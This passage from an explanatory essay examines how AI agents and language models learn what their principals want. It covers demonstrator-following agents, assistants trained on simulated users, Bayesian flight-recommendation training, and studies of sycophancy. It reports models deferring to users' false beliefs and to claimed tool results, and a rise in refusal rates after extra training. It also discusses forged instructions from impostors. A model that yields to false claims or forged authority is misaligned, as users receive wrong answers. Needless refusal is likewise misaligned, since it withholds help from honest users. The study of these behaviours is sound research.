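The best evidence against this pessimistic reading is a test in which Bhoopchand and colleagues replaced a share of the bot's movements with random noise, which the agent had not encountered in training. With up to 30% noise, the agent could still work out the route and remember it. With 50%, it could no longer continue alone, but it succeeded while the bot was there to follow. Above 50%, the bot's own behaviour became useless for the task.

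This shows that the agent can handle worse demonstrations than those it trained on. It can find a usable route in a demonstration full of stumbles, so it is probably doing something more abstract than copying each movement. Someone might conclude that it has learned to infer a demonstrator's goal despite the demonstrator's mistakes.

But the noise affects only the bot's movements, and its program still steers it towards the correct next sphere. A bot that wobbles on the way to B still arrives there, and an agent that follows it earns +1. At high noise the bot may sometimes stumble into a wrong sphere, but following it still earns a positive reward on average. Like the owner with a trembling arm, a clumsy bot gives the agent little reason to question where the demonstration leads. The anti-expert, by contrast, moves smoothly to the wrong spheres.

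| Demonstrator | Movement | Order | Result of following |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bot in training | Smooth | Correct | Full reward |
| Bot with up to 50% noise | Erratic | Mostly or entirely correct | Positive reward |
| Anti-expert | Smooth | Wrong | Heavy losses |

Robustness to noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to error. When engineers randomize a simulated owner's movements and then report that the robot copes with "imperfect" owners, their tests may not include a single case in which the owner indicates the wrong thing.

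Bhoopchand and colleagues note that they don't know whether the agent remembers a path across the ground or the order of the spheres. They suggest moving the spheres at the moment the bot disappears, while keeping the order the same. An agent that remembered a path would then go to empty places, and one that remembered the order would find the spheres in their new positions. This experiment would be useful, but success would not show that the agent infers intent, because an agent can remember an abstract sequence and still accept whatever sequence the bot demonstrates.

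### Learning from an expert without inferring its goal

The agent's success also shows how much a learner can acquire from a demonstrator without inferring anything about the demonstrator's mind. The agent learns an order it has never seen before, reproduces it in the demonstrated direction, and continues for thousands of steps. Trial and error, a memory, and pressure to track the bot's position can produce all of this. The agent doesn't need to represent what the bot is trying to achieve to earn the reward.

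Earlier work suggests the same. Ndousse and colleagues (2020) created the two-dimensional game on which GoalCycle3D builds. As Bhoopchand and colleagues describe it, their agents learned to use an expert's behaviour to solve hard exploration problems, which helped them do better on new tasks. An extra training objective, predicting the next step, was crucial. An agent whose experts are always competent can do well by learning that useful things happen where the expert goes, although predicting the next step can also involve modelling someone's goals.

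The agents might still represent the bot's goal and use it to choose the next sphere. But when copying would work equally well, successful learning from a demonstrator is not evidence that an agent infers intent. Bhoopchand and colleagues studied the imitation of behaviour, and they call it an open question whether similar training can give agents a "theory of mind", meaning an understanding of beliefs, desires and intentions.

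Finding out requires a demonstrator whose behaviour differs from its goal in a way the agent can see. A bot could head for the red sphere, slide down a slope into the blue one, and turn back towards the red. An agent that copies where the bot has been would enter the blue sphere, but one that infers where the bot was trying to go would skip it. The same simulator could run this test, since its program records the intended order whatever happens on the slope.

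### Learning whom to copy

Bhoopchand and colleagues were not surprised by the agent's behaviour with a wrong bot, because the agent had met only nearly perfect experts in training. They propose training with more varied experts, including noisy ones and some whose objectives differ from the agent's. They expect such an agent to develop *selective social learning*, which means deciding what to learn from which expert and when to explore for itself. They did not test this in either version of the work, and Shah and colleagues tested more varied training only in other games.

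In simulation, the proposal meets the two conditions for breaking a shared feature, but there are reasons to expect difficulties.

The noise has to come from errors in the bots' order, or from goals of their own that lead them to the wrong spheres. The test with the clumsy bot suggests that adding random movement would mostly produce more demonstrators worth following. The wrong bots also should not have a telltale sign, such as a lower speed, that works like the trainees' badges. Engineers could use regret-based training to find and multiply the harmful bots, provided that the simulator has a setting for the order a bot follows.

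The share of wrong bots also matters. With five spheres, a follower earns 5 per lap with a correct bot and −5 with an anti-expert, so if a share w of the bots are anti-experts, it averages 5 − 10w per lap after the first. At w = 1%, the follower averages 4.90, an agent that stops following anti-experts averages about 4.95 in the long run, and one that goes on to find the right order gets close to 5. Being selective therefore raises the reward by only 1% or 2%. In the maze experiments, domain randomization often failed when distinguishing cases were that rare.

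Adding many more wrong bots carries a different risk. At w = 50%, following earns nothing on average, so an agent that can't yet tell good bots from bad ones has no reason to start following any. In the experiment with the small world, the agent learned to experiment only after it had learned to follow and remember, and agents without a bot never learned to experiment. It might make sense to train with reliable bots first and then gradually add wrong ones, as the original training gradually added obstacles, but this would need to be tested.

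The training method itself would need a change. Automatic domain randomization widened the range of tasks when the transmission score was high and narrowed it when the score was low. Suppose an anti-expert earns −20 by the agent's order. An agent that follows it and then repeats its route also earns −20 in both conditions with the bot, and 0 alone. Its transmission score is

½ × (−20/−20) + ½ × (−20/−20) = 1.

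By this measure, an agent that copied every mistake would get a perfect score, while one that sensibly ignored the anti-expert would score about 0. The curriculum would then make the tasks easier when an agent became selective, as if its performance had fallen. Engineers could avoid this by calculating the score only with correct bots, or by comparing the agent's reward with the best possible one.

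If all of this succeeds, the agent will learn to abandon a bot after a few penalties and would pass the test with the anti-expert. But "follow the demonstrator until a penalty arrives" is still a rule about following, and it works in GoalCycle3D because the reward is visible at every step. A household robot may receive no such signal. For instance, the owner who wanted decaffeinated coffee gave the robot full marks for bringing the wrong jar.

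Experts with different objectives could teach the agent something closer to intent inference, if it can observe signs of each expert's objective. One bot might collect spheres in the order that rewards the agent, while another follows an order that rewards only that bot, and their earlier behaviour might reveal which is which. The agent would then have to learn about a demonstrator's goal before deciding whether to copy its behaviour. Without such clues, the agent can't distinguish two bots that move with equal confidence until it receives the first penalty, so it can learn only to react to that penalty.

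## Assistants trained on simulated users and tested on people: consistency and cooperation

A chatbot often needs several messages to find out what someone wants. To train it for such conversations, engineers need someone or something to write the user's messages. Real people are slow and expensive, and a half-trained assistant serves them badly, so many engineers use a *user simulator* instead. This is a program, usually a language model, that plays the user. Engineers give it a goal, such as getting a shorter version of a letter, and tell it to write as a person with that goal would.

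Developers can simulate as many principals as they can pay for, each with a different goal. But the same language model generates all of these simulated users, so they may share its tendencies.

### What role-played users have in common

The τ-bench test has an agent handle requests to an airline or a shop while a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer and compared them with 31 language-model simulators, keeping the agent and the 165 tasks fixed. The table gives the share of customers' messages with each property, for people and for GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

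| Property of the message | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switches to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to put names, order numbers and dates into their messages before being asked. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulators often politely tried something else. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

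The people in this study were role-playing too, and the researchers measured traits such as politeness with word lists, so the percentages are approximate. But studies in other settings also found differences between simulated and real users. *AutoSim* (2026) found that a language model playing a search engine user wrote an average of 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Rewriting the model's instructions changed such averages, but a classifier could still easily tell its sessions from real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap for 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. It combines two simulators with different strengths as a first step towards closing the gap.

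*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) also cites findings that simulated participants answer questions more accurately than people do, and that simulated customers differ less from group to group than real ones. A population of role-played users may therefore be too competent, and less varied than its list of goals suggests.

These habits allow an assistant to learn a proxy goal. Suppose every simulated owner of a household robot immediately says that she wants the blue cup from the second shelf, and never corrects herself. A robot whose goal is to carry out the first message will then earn full reward. It has no reason to learn to ask questions or notice when a later remark doesn't fit the first.

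The reward can have similar problems. In τ-bench, a program checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Known errors in the benchmark may explain some of this disagreement. GPT-5.1 rated the conversations more generously than people did on how human the agent seemed and whether the rater would use it again. An engineer who lets the simulator grade the assistant may therefore be training it to satisfy a user who is easier to please than real people are.

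### Changing only the simulator

It doesn't follow that unrealistic users make a worse assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this directly. They trained copies of one small assistant, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. Only the simulator differed between the copies. All four simulators in the main comparison came from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

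- Basic role-play: the model receives a goal and instructions to act as a user.
- Real opening: a real person's message starts the conversation, and the model writes the rest.
- Personas: each conversation adds a randomly drawn description, such as an impatient user who expects fast, short answers.
- Fine-tuned: the model first trains on the users' side of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, so that it imitates what people wrote.

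The goals also came from WildChat. Another language model summarized what each real user had wanted, and the simulator received this summary but the assistant did not. After at most five exchanges, two judge models read the conversation and the goal, and scored the assistant from 0 to 10. The score therefore didn't depend on the simulated user claiming to be satisfied, which partly meets the independent scoring condition.

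Suh and colleagues then tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that they had kept out of training. The assistant writes the next reply, and three judge models compare it with a checklist for that conversation, which has about 11 items on average. An assistant wins a conversation if its reply satisfies more items than its rival's, with an adjustment for ties.

| Simulator used in training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Wins against the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator | Checklist items satisfied |
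| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 31.6% | 51.1% |
| Basic role-play | 55.4% | 36.1% | 53.6% |
| Real opening | 59.9% | 40.0% | 56.6% |
| Personas | 61.3% | 41.5% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% | – | 61.5% |

The win rates have margins of error just under three percentage points. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over basic role-play was largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing, where it was 10 to 13 percentage points on the checklist. The difference was not significant in mathematics and coding, probably because success there depends more on solving the problem than on finding out what the user wants.

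The assistants were then tested with 283 people, who each chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and worked on it for at least five turns. At each turn, participants saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, picked the better one and continued from there. The assistant trained with basic role-play won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, so the training had made no detectable difference. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of those with the assistant trained with role-play.

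Participants often found the role-play-trained assistant's responses thorough and polished, but also stiff and full of bullet points. They described the other assistant's responses as more personal and more attentive to context, though some found them too long. Both assistants had greatly improved their scores with their own simulated partners during training.

### Personas as a test of the claim

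The persona condition comes close to a direct test of the claim that a wide enough range of principals teaches an agent to infer intent. The engineers took a population with different goals and added different temperaments. On the checklist, personas closed about half of the gap between basic role-play and the fine-tuned simulator. But the assistant trained on real users' messages still won 58.5% of its comparisons with the persona-trained one.

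It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the variety of personas. The persona-trained assistant's win rate was only 51.0% against the assistant whose simulated users just started with a real message, and that difference is within the margin of error. The user study did not include the persona-trained assistant, so all the evidence about it comes from language models acting as judges.

Suh and colleagues also paired the trained assistants with simulators that weren't used in their training. The scores below are the judges' averages on a scale from 0 to 100. They are comparable within a row but not between rows, because high scores are easier to get with some simulators than with others.

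| Partner in the test | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic role-play | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Personas | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator, new to all | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The persona-trained assistant did almost as well as the best assistant with other role-played users, but it was 6 points behind with the second fine-tuned simulator, which had learned from conversations with other chatbots in another period. One would expect this if all the personas shared something that real users lack. An engineer who tested the assistant only on new personas would have missed most of the problem.

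Perhaps the personas are like the owners with trembling arms, who moved differently but still pointed at the right object. An impatient role-played user writes more curtly, but the same model still determines what the user reveals and when. Or this list of personas may have been poor, and a better one would do more. Zhou and colleagues tried something like this on 50 tasks, using a persona prompt based on the differences they had found. Some of the simulator's behaviour became more human and some less, and its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They caution that such a small experiment can't rule out better prompts.

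Suh and colleagues also replaced the persona simulator's model with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters, but the resulting assistants were not significantly better. Size did help when the simulators were fine-tuned, and the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter simulator had a 56.8% win rate against the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter simulator. A larger model seems to imitate real users more closely when it is fine-tuned on their messages, whereas a larger role-player probably just writes more fluently.

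### What the real messages added

The result also supports a version of the claim. The fine-tuned simulator exposed the assistant to vague requests and users who withheld information, and the assistant then did better with people it had never met. Suh and colleagues suggest that it improved because it had trained on a broader range of user behaviour. That range came from real people rather than from a language model's default output.

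The study does not show whether the assistant learned to infer intent. It measured preferences and checklist scores, and an assistant can improve on both by writing clearer or more specific replies. The study also does not isolate the effect of consistency, because the fine-tuned simulator differs from role-play in style, vagueness, cooperation and much else.

With all four simulators, each conversation has a single goal, which a language model extracted from what the real user wrote. If the user switched from wanting a formal letter to wanting a joke, the model still had to describe one goal, and the judges scored the whole conversation against it. If the user asked for the wrong thing throughout, the model probably recorded that as the goal. So the fine-tuned simulator can imitate how confused people write, but the reward is computed as if they had one goal and stated it correctly.

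Training a simulator on human data doesn't guarantee that it will behave like a realistic user, either. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to simulate users or human-like behaviour. One was UserLM-8B, an earlier model whose approach Suh and colleagues followed. It scored 62.0 for realism, well below the 76.0 of the best general-purpose model, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the agent's low success rates with these four simulators to the simulators' trouble following complex role-playing instructions. The two studies don't contradict each other, because booking a particular flight under an airline's rules demands more of a simulator than chatting about a blog post, but a simulator that is good for training in one setting may be poor in another.

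### Travellers who always choose what they prefer

Consistency is easier to study when the simulated user only makes choices. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built the kind of flight-booking assistant that Shah and colleagues had imagined. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which one the traveller chose.

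Each simulated traveller has a hidden weight of −1, −½, 0, ½ or 1 for each of the four features and chooses the flight with the highest weighted total. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 combinations, excluding the one where every weight is zero, and all appear equally often, so the travellers cover every goal this scale allows. The flights are new every time, so copying earlier choices doesn't help, and the assistant has to infer the preferences behind them. But every traveller always chooses the flight she prefers.

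Qiu and colleagues compared two ways of teaching this. Both fine-tuned a language model on 6,240 example conversations, ten for each traveller. One set taught the model to imitate an assistant that always recommended the right flight. The other taught it to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. The program starts with all 624 travellers equally likely and rules out those whose tastes don't fit the choices so far. It then makes its best guess, which is often wrong in early rounds.

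After each round they tested the assistants on 100 new sets of flights. These are the results for Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, where random guessing would score 33%:

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 37% | 37% |
| Taught with right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Taught with the program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| The program itself | 58% | 81% |

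Two other small models gave similar results. People who played the assistant for some of the same travellers went from 39% to 47%. The models taught with the program's guesses were also much better than untrained ones at recommending hotels and real products from an online shop, though they had not been trained on either task.

Ortega and colleagues' theory suggests that training on right answers alone should eventually lead to Bayesian predictions, since those minimize the average error. Here, that training got the models only part of the way, and Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement from adding more examples. Both methods used the same travellers, so the difference in results came entirely from the teaching. Training on a varied population can reward inference without ensuring that a model learns to do it well.

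### People whose choices don't match their preferences

Qiu and colleagues then recruited 500 people as travellers. Each person rated how much they cared about the four features and chose a flight in each of five rounds. The instructions told them to stick to their stated preferences, and they had to think for at least 30 seconds before each choice. Even so, their ratings predicted only 60% of their choices.

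The exact program and the models taught with its guesses did worse with these people than with the simulated travellers. Those models still improved from round to round, did better than the models taught with right answers, and beat the untrained versions in some model families. The untrained models did better with people than with the simulated travellers, but did not improve as they saw more choices. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that without specific training, language models often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Most of the participants did want cheap flights, so that rule worked quite well without any inference about the individual.

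Qiu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to inconsistency, which can come from inattention or other biases. Some of the mismatch may also come from how they calculated the predictions. If a person only minds flights before six in the morning, a weight on departure time can't represent that preference, so her choices may look inconsistent when they aren't.

It therefore matters which record of the goal is used to score the models. Qiu and colleagues scored the Gemma models on new sets of flights against the preferences people had stated. The model taught with the program's guesses did best, although the untrained model started ahead of it and got worse as it saw more choices.

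A careless choice of flight causes the same problem for the exact program as the fuse drawer. Suppose a traveller who only cares about price chooses the cheapest flight four times, then misreads the list and chooses an expensive one that leaves late. Her true taste doesn't fit the fifth choice, so the program permanently rules it out. One of the other 624 tastes, an odd mixture of thrift and fondness for late departures, may fit all five.

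Now suppose the program allowed for errors, with an 80% chance of choosing the preferred flight and 10% for each of the others. (These numbers are invented.) The five choices would then have these probabilities:

- only cares about price, with one slip: 0.8⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.041
- odd taste, with no slip: 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328

The odd taste still fits eight times as well as the true one, so the program would favour it if all tastes were equally common. If people who care only about price were 40 times as common, the program would favour the true taste by five to one. The program needs a realistic error rate and realistic frequencies of tastes, and the simulated population had neither.

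The fine-tuned models, however, handled errors better than this argument suggests. Qiu and colleagues tested Gemma with simulated travellers who chose a flight they didn't prefer with some fixed probability. When that probability was between 10% and 60%, the model that had learned from the program's guesses was more accurate than the program. The fine-tuned models also beat the program with real people. Like the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, this is evidence that a network doesn't always assign zero probability to something that had zero probability in its training population. One possible reason is that an approximate learner never quite rules anything out. Another is that Gemma's earlier training included text about people's mistakes.

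Accuracy still fell as errors became more common. The errors were random and appeared only in testing, so the experiment does not show how much a model would gain from training with inconsistent travellers.

### What the flight training installs

A model could match the program's recommendations without any internal estimate of what the traveller wants. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for such an estimate in the same models and found that simple probes, which read information from a network's activations, could recover a belief about each of the traveller's preferences. The beliefs recovered from the Gemma model taught with the program's guesses were closer to the exact program's than those recovered from the one taught with right answers.

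To find out whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers shifted the activations towards a pattern typical of a particular preference, such as for low prices. They then checked whether the model's recommendation changed when the exact program's recommendation would have changed, and otherwise stayed the same. The model taught with the program's guesses scored 0.77, while the one taught with right answers scored 0.52, close to chance.

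Tsvilodub and colleagues also calculated recommendations directly from the decoded beliefs. For the model taught with right answers, this raised agreement with the program from 69% to 78%, so the model had more information about the traveller than it was using. For the other model, agreement rose only from 84% to 86%, so its recommendations were already about as good as its beliefs allowed, though the researchers conclude that it is "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker".

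This is the best evidence so far that training on varied principals can produce something worth calling intent inference. The model has an estimate of what the traveller wants, separate from any one choice, and its recommendations partly depend on that estimate. The estimate could form because, in this task, the same taste leads to different choices when the flights change. But the program that taught the model treated every choice as an accurate sign of what the traveller wanted.

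When Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the effect of noise by making one of a traveller's choices random, both fine-tuned models agreed with the program about as often as before. Agreement fell significantly when three choices were random. However, the program saw the same random choices and treated them as genuine, so a model that agreed with it didn't necessarily serve the traveller well.

### Asking twice and changing one's mind

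Training with perfectly consistent users can also penalize habits that would be useful with people. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a Bayesian program that chooses its own questions. In one task, a simulated film fan with hidden tastes answers ten questions about which of two films it prefers, then receives a recommendation. The untrained model's recommendations ranked about halfway down the fan's list of unseen films, and the trained model's about a tenth of the way down.

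For mathematical convenience, the program assumes that an answer may occasionally be wrong, so it sometimes asks about the same two films again. This could catch a person's mistake, but the simulated fan always gives the same answer, so the repeated question wastes one of the ten turns. If engineers rewarded the model for its results with such fans, it would learn never to double-check. Li and colleagues also found that the skill didn't transfer to a kind of task absent from training, so it was narrower than in the flight experiments.

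A change of mind raises a similar problem. In the flight task, a traveller's taste stays fixed for all five rounds. Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the first four rounds and found no significant change in the fine-tuned models' agreement with the program. They count this as a success, because when the taste is fixed, Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever the order of her choices.

But suppose a traveller picks the cheapest flight three times, gets a job with an expense account, and then picks the fastest flight twice. An assistant that ignores order would treat her the same as someone who picked the fastest flight twice, lost such a job, and then picked the cheapest flight three times, even though she now wants a fast flight and the other traveller wants a cheap one.

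Engineers could add such travellers to the simulator by changing the hidden weights after a random round and scoring the assistant against the new weights. The current simulated travellers' weights stay fixed, so an assistant that relied mainly on the last two rounds would discard good evidence and do worse. Training would remove that habit, which the assistant needs when somebody changes her mind.

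## Language models with mistaken or dishonest users: honesty

A language model sees what its user writes, much as a household robot sees where its owner's arm points. Words can mislead in three ways. The robot's owner may say that the cups are in the fuse drawer because she mistakenly believes it. She may say that she wants the television on for herself when she only wants to please a visitor. Or someone else may have written the words, as when a guest leaves a note signed with the owner's name. If every user in training was well informed, candid and who they claimed to be, a model could ignore all three possibilities and still earn full reward.

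A sincere mistake reflects a user's competence rather than their honesty, but whether the user is mistaken or lying, the model receives the same false sentence and has to decide how much weight to give it.

### How far an opinion should move an answer

*Sycophancy* is a model's excessive agreement with its user. It is hard to judge how much agreement is excessive because a user's opinion is evidence. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B 10%, and the user says the answer is B. If users are right about such questions 80% of the time, the odds of B rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%, so the model should become less sure of A but still choose it. If users are right 95% of the time, the odds become 19:9, and the model should switch to B. A test that only counts changed answers therefore can't show how many of the changes were mistakes.

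*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with a Bayesian standard. The tasks were predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether it was acceptable in a particular culture. A model first estimated how probable an outcome was, and how probable a piece of evidence would be with and without that outcome. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should assign to the outcome after seeing the evidence. Suppose a model gives the outcome a 40% probability, and the evidence a 60% probability with the outcome and 20% without it. Its new estimate should be 67%, so if it answers 85%, it has raised its estimate too much. Because the standard is built from the model's own estimates, it can be used even for moral questions with no agreed answer.

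The researchers then added an opinion and attributed it either to a named third person or to the user. The table gives the resulting shifts in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A shift of 1.16 raises a probability of 50% to 76%, and a shift of 0.07 raises it to 52%.

| Model | Adding a third person's opinion | Extra shift when the opinion is the user's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −0.04 | 1.16 |
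| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All six models gave the user's opinion extra weight, though the two commercial models added very little. GPT-4o mini shifted its answers mainly because someone held the opinion, regardless of who that was.

Agreeing with the user sometimes made the models more rational. When a model had overshot the Bayesian answer, moving towards the user's view increased its error, but when it had fallen short, the same movement usually reduced it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the error rose by 0.03 in the first case and fell by 0.09 in the second. The first effect is partly true by definition, because moving further past a target always increases the distance to it. The Bayesian answer also leaves out any information that the user's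 opinion itself carries. Only the comparison with a third person allows for this, and it does so imperfectly, since a user may know more about her own case than a stranger does.

Atwell and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest Llama model on 600 of its most consistent estimates. Afterwards, the model treated the user and a third person more alike, but it was still easy to sway. The extra weight for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, while the shift for a third person's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66, so the total effect of a user's opinion only fell from 1.16 to 0.78. With a second way of eliciting the probabilities, the total rose from 0.51 to 0.77.

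### The same claim from somebody else

Newer models show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave multiple-choice questions to Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna). When a model answered a question correctly, they added a sentence supporting the wrong option that another language model rated most plausible. They then varied who made the claim.

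The models deferred to the user more often than to a neutral third party, but they deferred to an expert or a reference work far more often than to the user. They also deferred to a source more often when the prompt said it had been more accurate in the past. When the user and a trustworthy-looking source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their minds usually sided with the source. A model whose only rule was to agree with the user would not behave this way.

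Shapira and colleagues tested whether the models still agreed in order to please the user. They told a model either that the user would see its answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. Both versions said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief moved the answers by about the same amount either way, although a separate check confirmed that the models understood who the audience was. This is good evidence against a calculated attempt to win this user's approval. It doesn't rule out a habit of agreeing that earlier training rewarded with approval, since such a habit can persist even when the user won't see the answer.

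Another comparison included questions that the models had first answered incorrectly. For these, the user or the source suggested the right answer. The table shows how often two of the models adopted a suggestion.

| Who made the suggestion | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user | 21% | 78% |
| A source described as trustworthy | 27% | 98% |

Opus 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 by the usual measure, but it also accepts far fewer suggestions from a good source. The gap between its rates of deference to the user and to a good source is 6 percentage points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. Similarly, a robot that ignored where its owner pointed would never bring the wrong thing because she pointed badly, but it would be no better at working out what she wanted. Instructions that warned the models against sycophancy also reduced deference to both the user and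 good sources, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87.

The two kinds of deference seem to depend on some of the same weights. In two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, that supported sycophantic answers and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, even with new questions and phrasings, and general abilities stayed almost intact. But the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, although the researchers had not used such corrections to choose the weights. When they repeated the search using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original search with a new random sample gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two kinds of deference share a substantial part of these weights, but not all of them.

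Several training histories would explain these results equally well. The users in training may have shared a feature, such as being right nearly all the time. People who rated the answers may have preferred agreement. Pretraining may have taught the models that what a document asserts usually holds for the rest of that document. Developers publish little of the data that they use to train deployed models, so an outside researcher can measure how much a model defers but can't confidently trace the deference to one of these causes.

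### A false purpose

A lie about a purpose is harder to deal with than a false belief, because the model may have nothing to check it against. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help getting into an online account that they say belonged to a relative who has died. Ten are lying, and their messages read just like the others. As with the two owners who pointed silently at the fuse drawer, no policy can help all the honest users without also helping the liars.

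The model can still weigh the stakes. Suppose there are 990 honest users and 10 liars, and that helping an honest user does good worth 1 while helping a liar does harm H. Helping everybody is then worth 990 − 10H, which is positive as long as H is below 99. The sensible response therefore depends on how common liars are. A model that estimated this from a population of truthful users would put the share of liars at zero and help however large H was.

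Caution makes a model less helpful to honest users. In the study of beneficial traits by Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI, training raised the model's refusal rate from 13.2% to 23.9% on alignment tests, many of which deliberately ask for something unsafe, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Refusals don't account for the model's better results, because it also scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers looked only at cases where neither model had refused. But the refusal rates combine truthful users and liars, so they show how much more cautious the model became, not whether it became more cautious with the right people.

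### Borrowed authority

Text can be presented as having authority over facts or authority to give orders. Shapira and colleagues measured something close to the first kind. In one condition, models called a lookup tool that returned a wrong answer. In another, the user merely said that the tool had returned that answer. The user's report influenced most of the models nearly as much as the real result did.

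That is reasonable if users report such things truthfully. But anyone can type that a tool gave some answer, or that a source has been right 95% of the time, and in these experiments the model had only the wording of the prompt as evidence. If every report in training had been accurate, "the tool returned B" and "the user says the tool returned B" would have been equally good evidence, so a model would have had no reason to treat them differently.

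When someone falsely claims the authority to give orders, the problem is different, because the model has to work out whose instructions count. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested a related ability by starting each conversation with a short text that told the model what kind of character to play. The table shows average scores across five health and mental health evaluations, where higher is better.

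| Text before the conversation | Standard training | With beneficial-trait training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Play a careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |
| Play a bad medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give disallowed mental health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |

The beneficial-trait model resisted the harmful instructions much better, and it followed the helpful one just as readily. Its responses seem to have depended on the content of the instructions. This gives some protection against impostors, because many forged orders are harmful. It would not help when a forged order is harmless apart from who wrote it, as when a guest signs the owner's name to a note requesting the good towels. To recognize such a forgery, a model needs evidence about where the text came from and training to take that evidence into account.

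### What a language model already knows about people

The strongest objection to the argument from shared features is that language models also learn about dishonest and mistaken people from pretraining. Their pretraining data includes text about swindlers and forged letters, and countless forum posts by people who were certain and wrong. Even if every user in fine-tuning had been honest and correct, a model would start with a realistic estimate of how often people lie or err, so its prior probability for a mistaken user would not be zero. The robot that assigns zero probability to a pointing mistake would then be a poor guide to language models.

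The models that Shapira and colleagues tested gave more weight to sources with better records, as a reader who knew something about reliability would. In the flight-booking experiments, a fine-tuned Gemma model coped with travellers who sometimes chose at random, although it was fine-tuned only on consistent ones.

But a model can know that users make mistakes and still go along with them. In the main experiments with the four newer models, each model had already answered the questions correctly on its own, yet a single sentence often made it change its answer.

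Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how fine-tuning can produce this result. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and training then makes the language model more likely to give answers with a high predicted reward. In an idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the predicted reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

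Suppose that before this training, a model agrees with a user's false belief with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the answers that agree, and m₀ the average over the answers that don't. The probability of agreeing then changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀ is the rescaling factor. Agreement increases whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model almost never agrees, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conclude that the effect all but disappears if the model is confident in what it knows whatever the user believes.

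This formula expresses the pretraining rejoinder mathematically and shows the rejoinder's limits. The table applies the formula to two invented ratios of m₁ to m₀.

| Agreement before training | After training, m₁/m₀ = 3 | After training, m₁/m₀ = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 75% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 43% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 3% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 50% |

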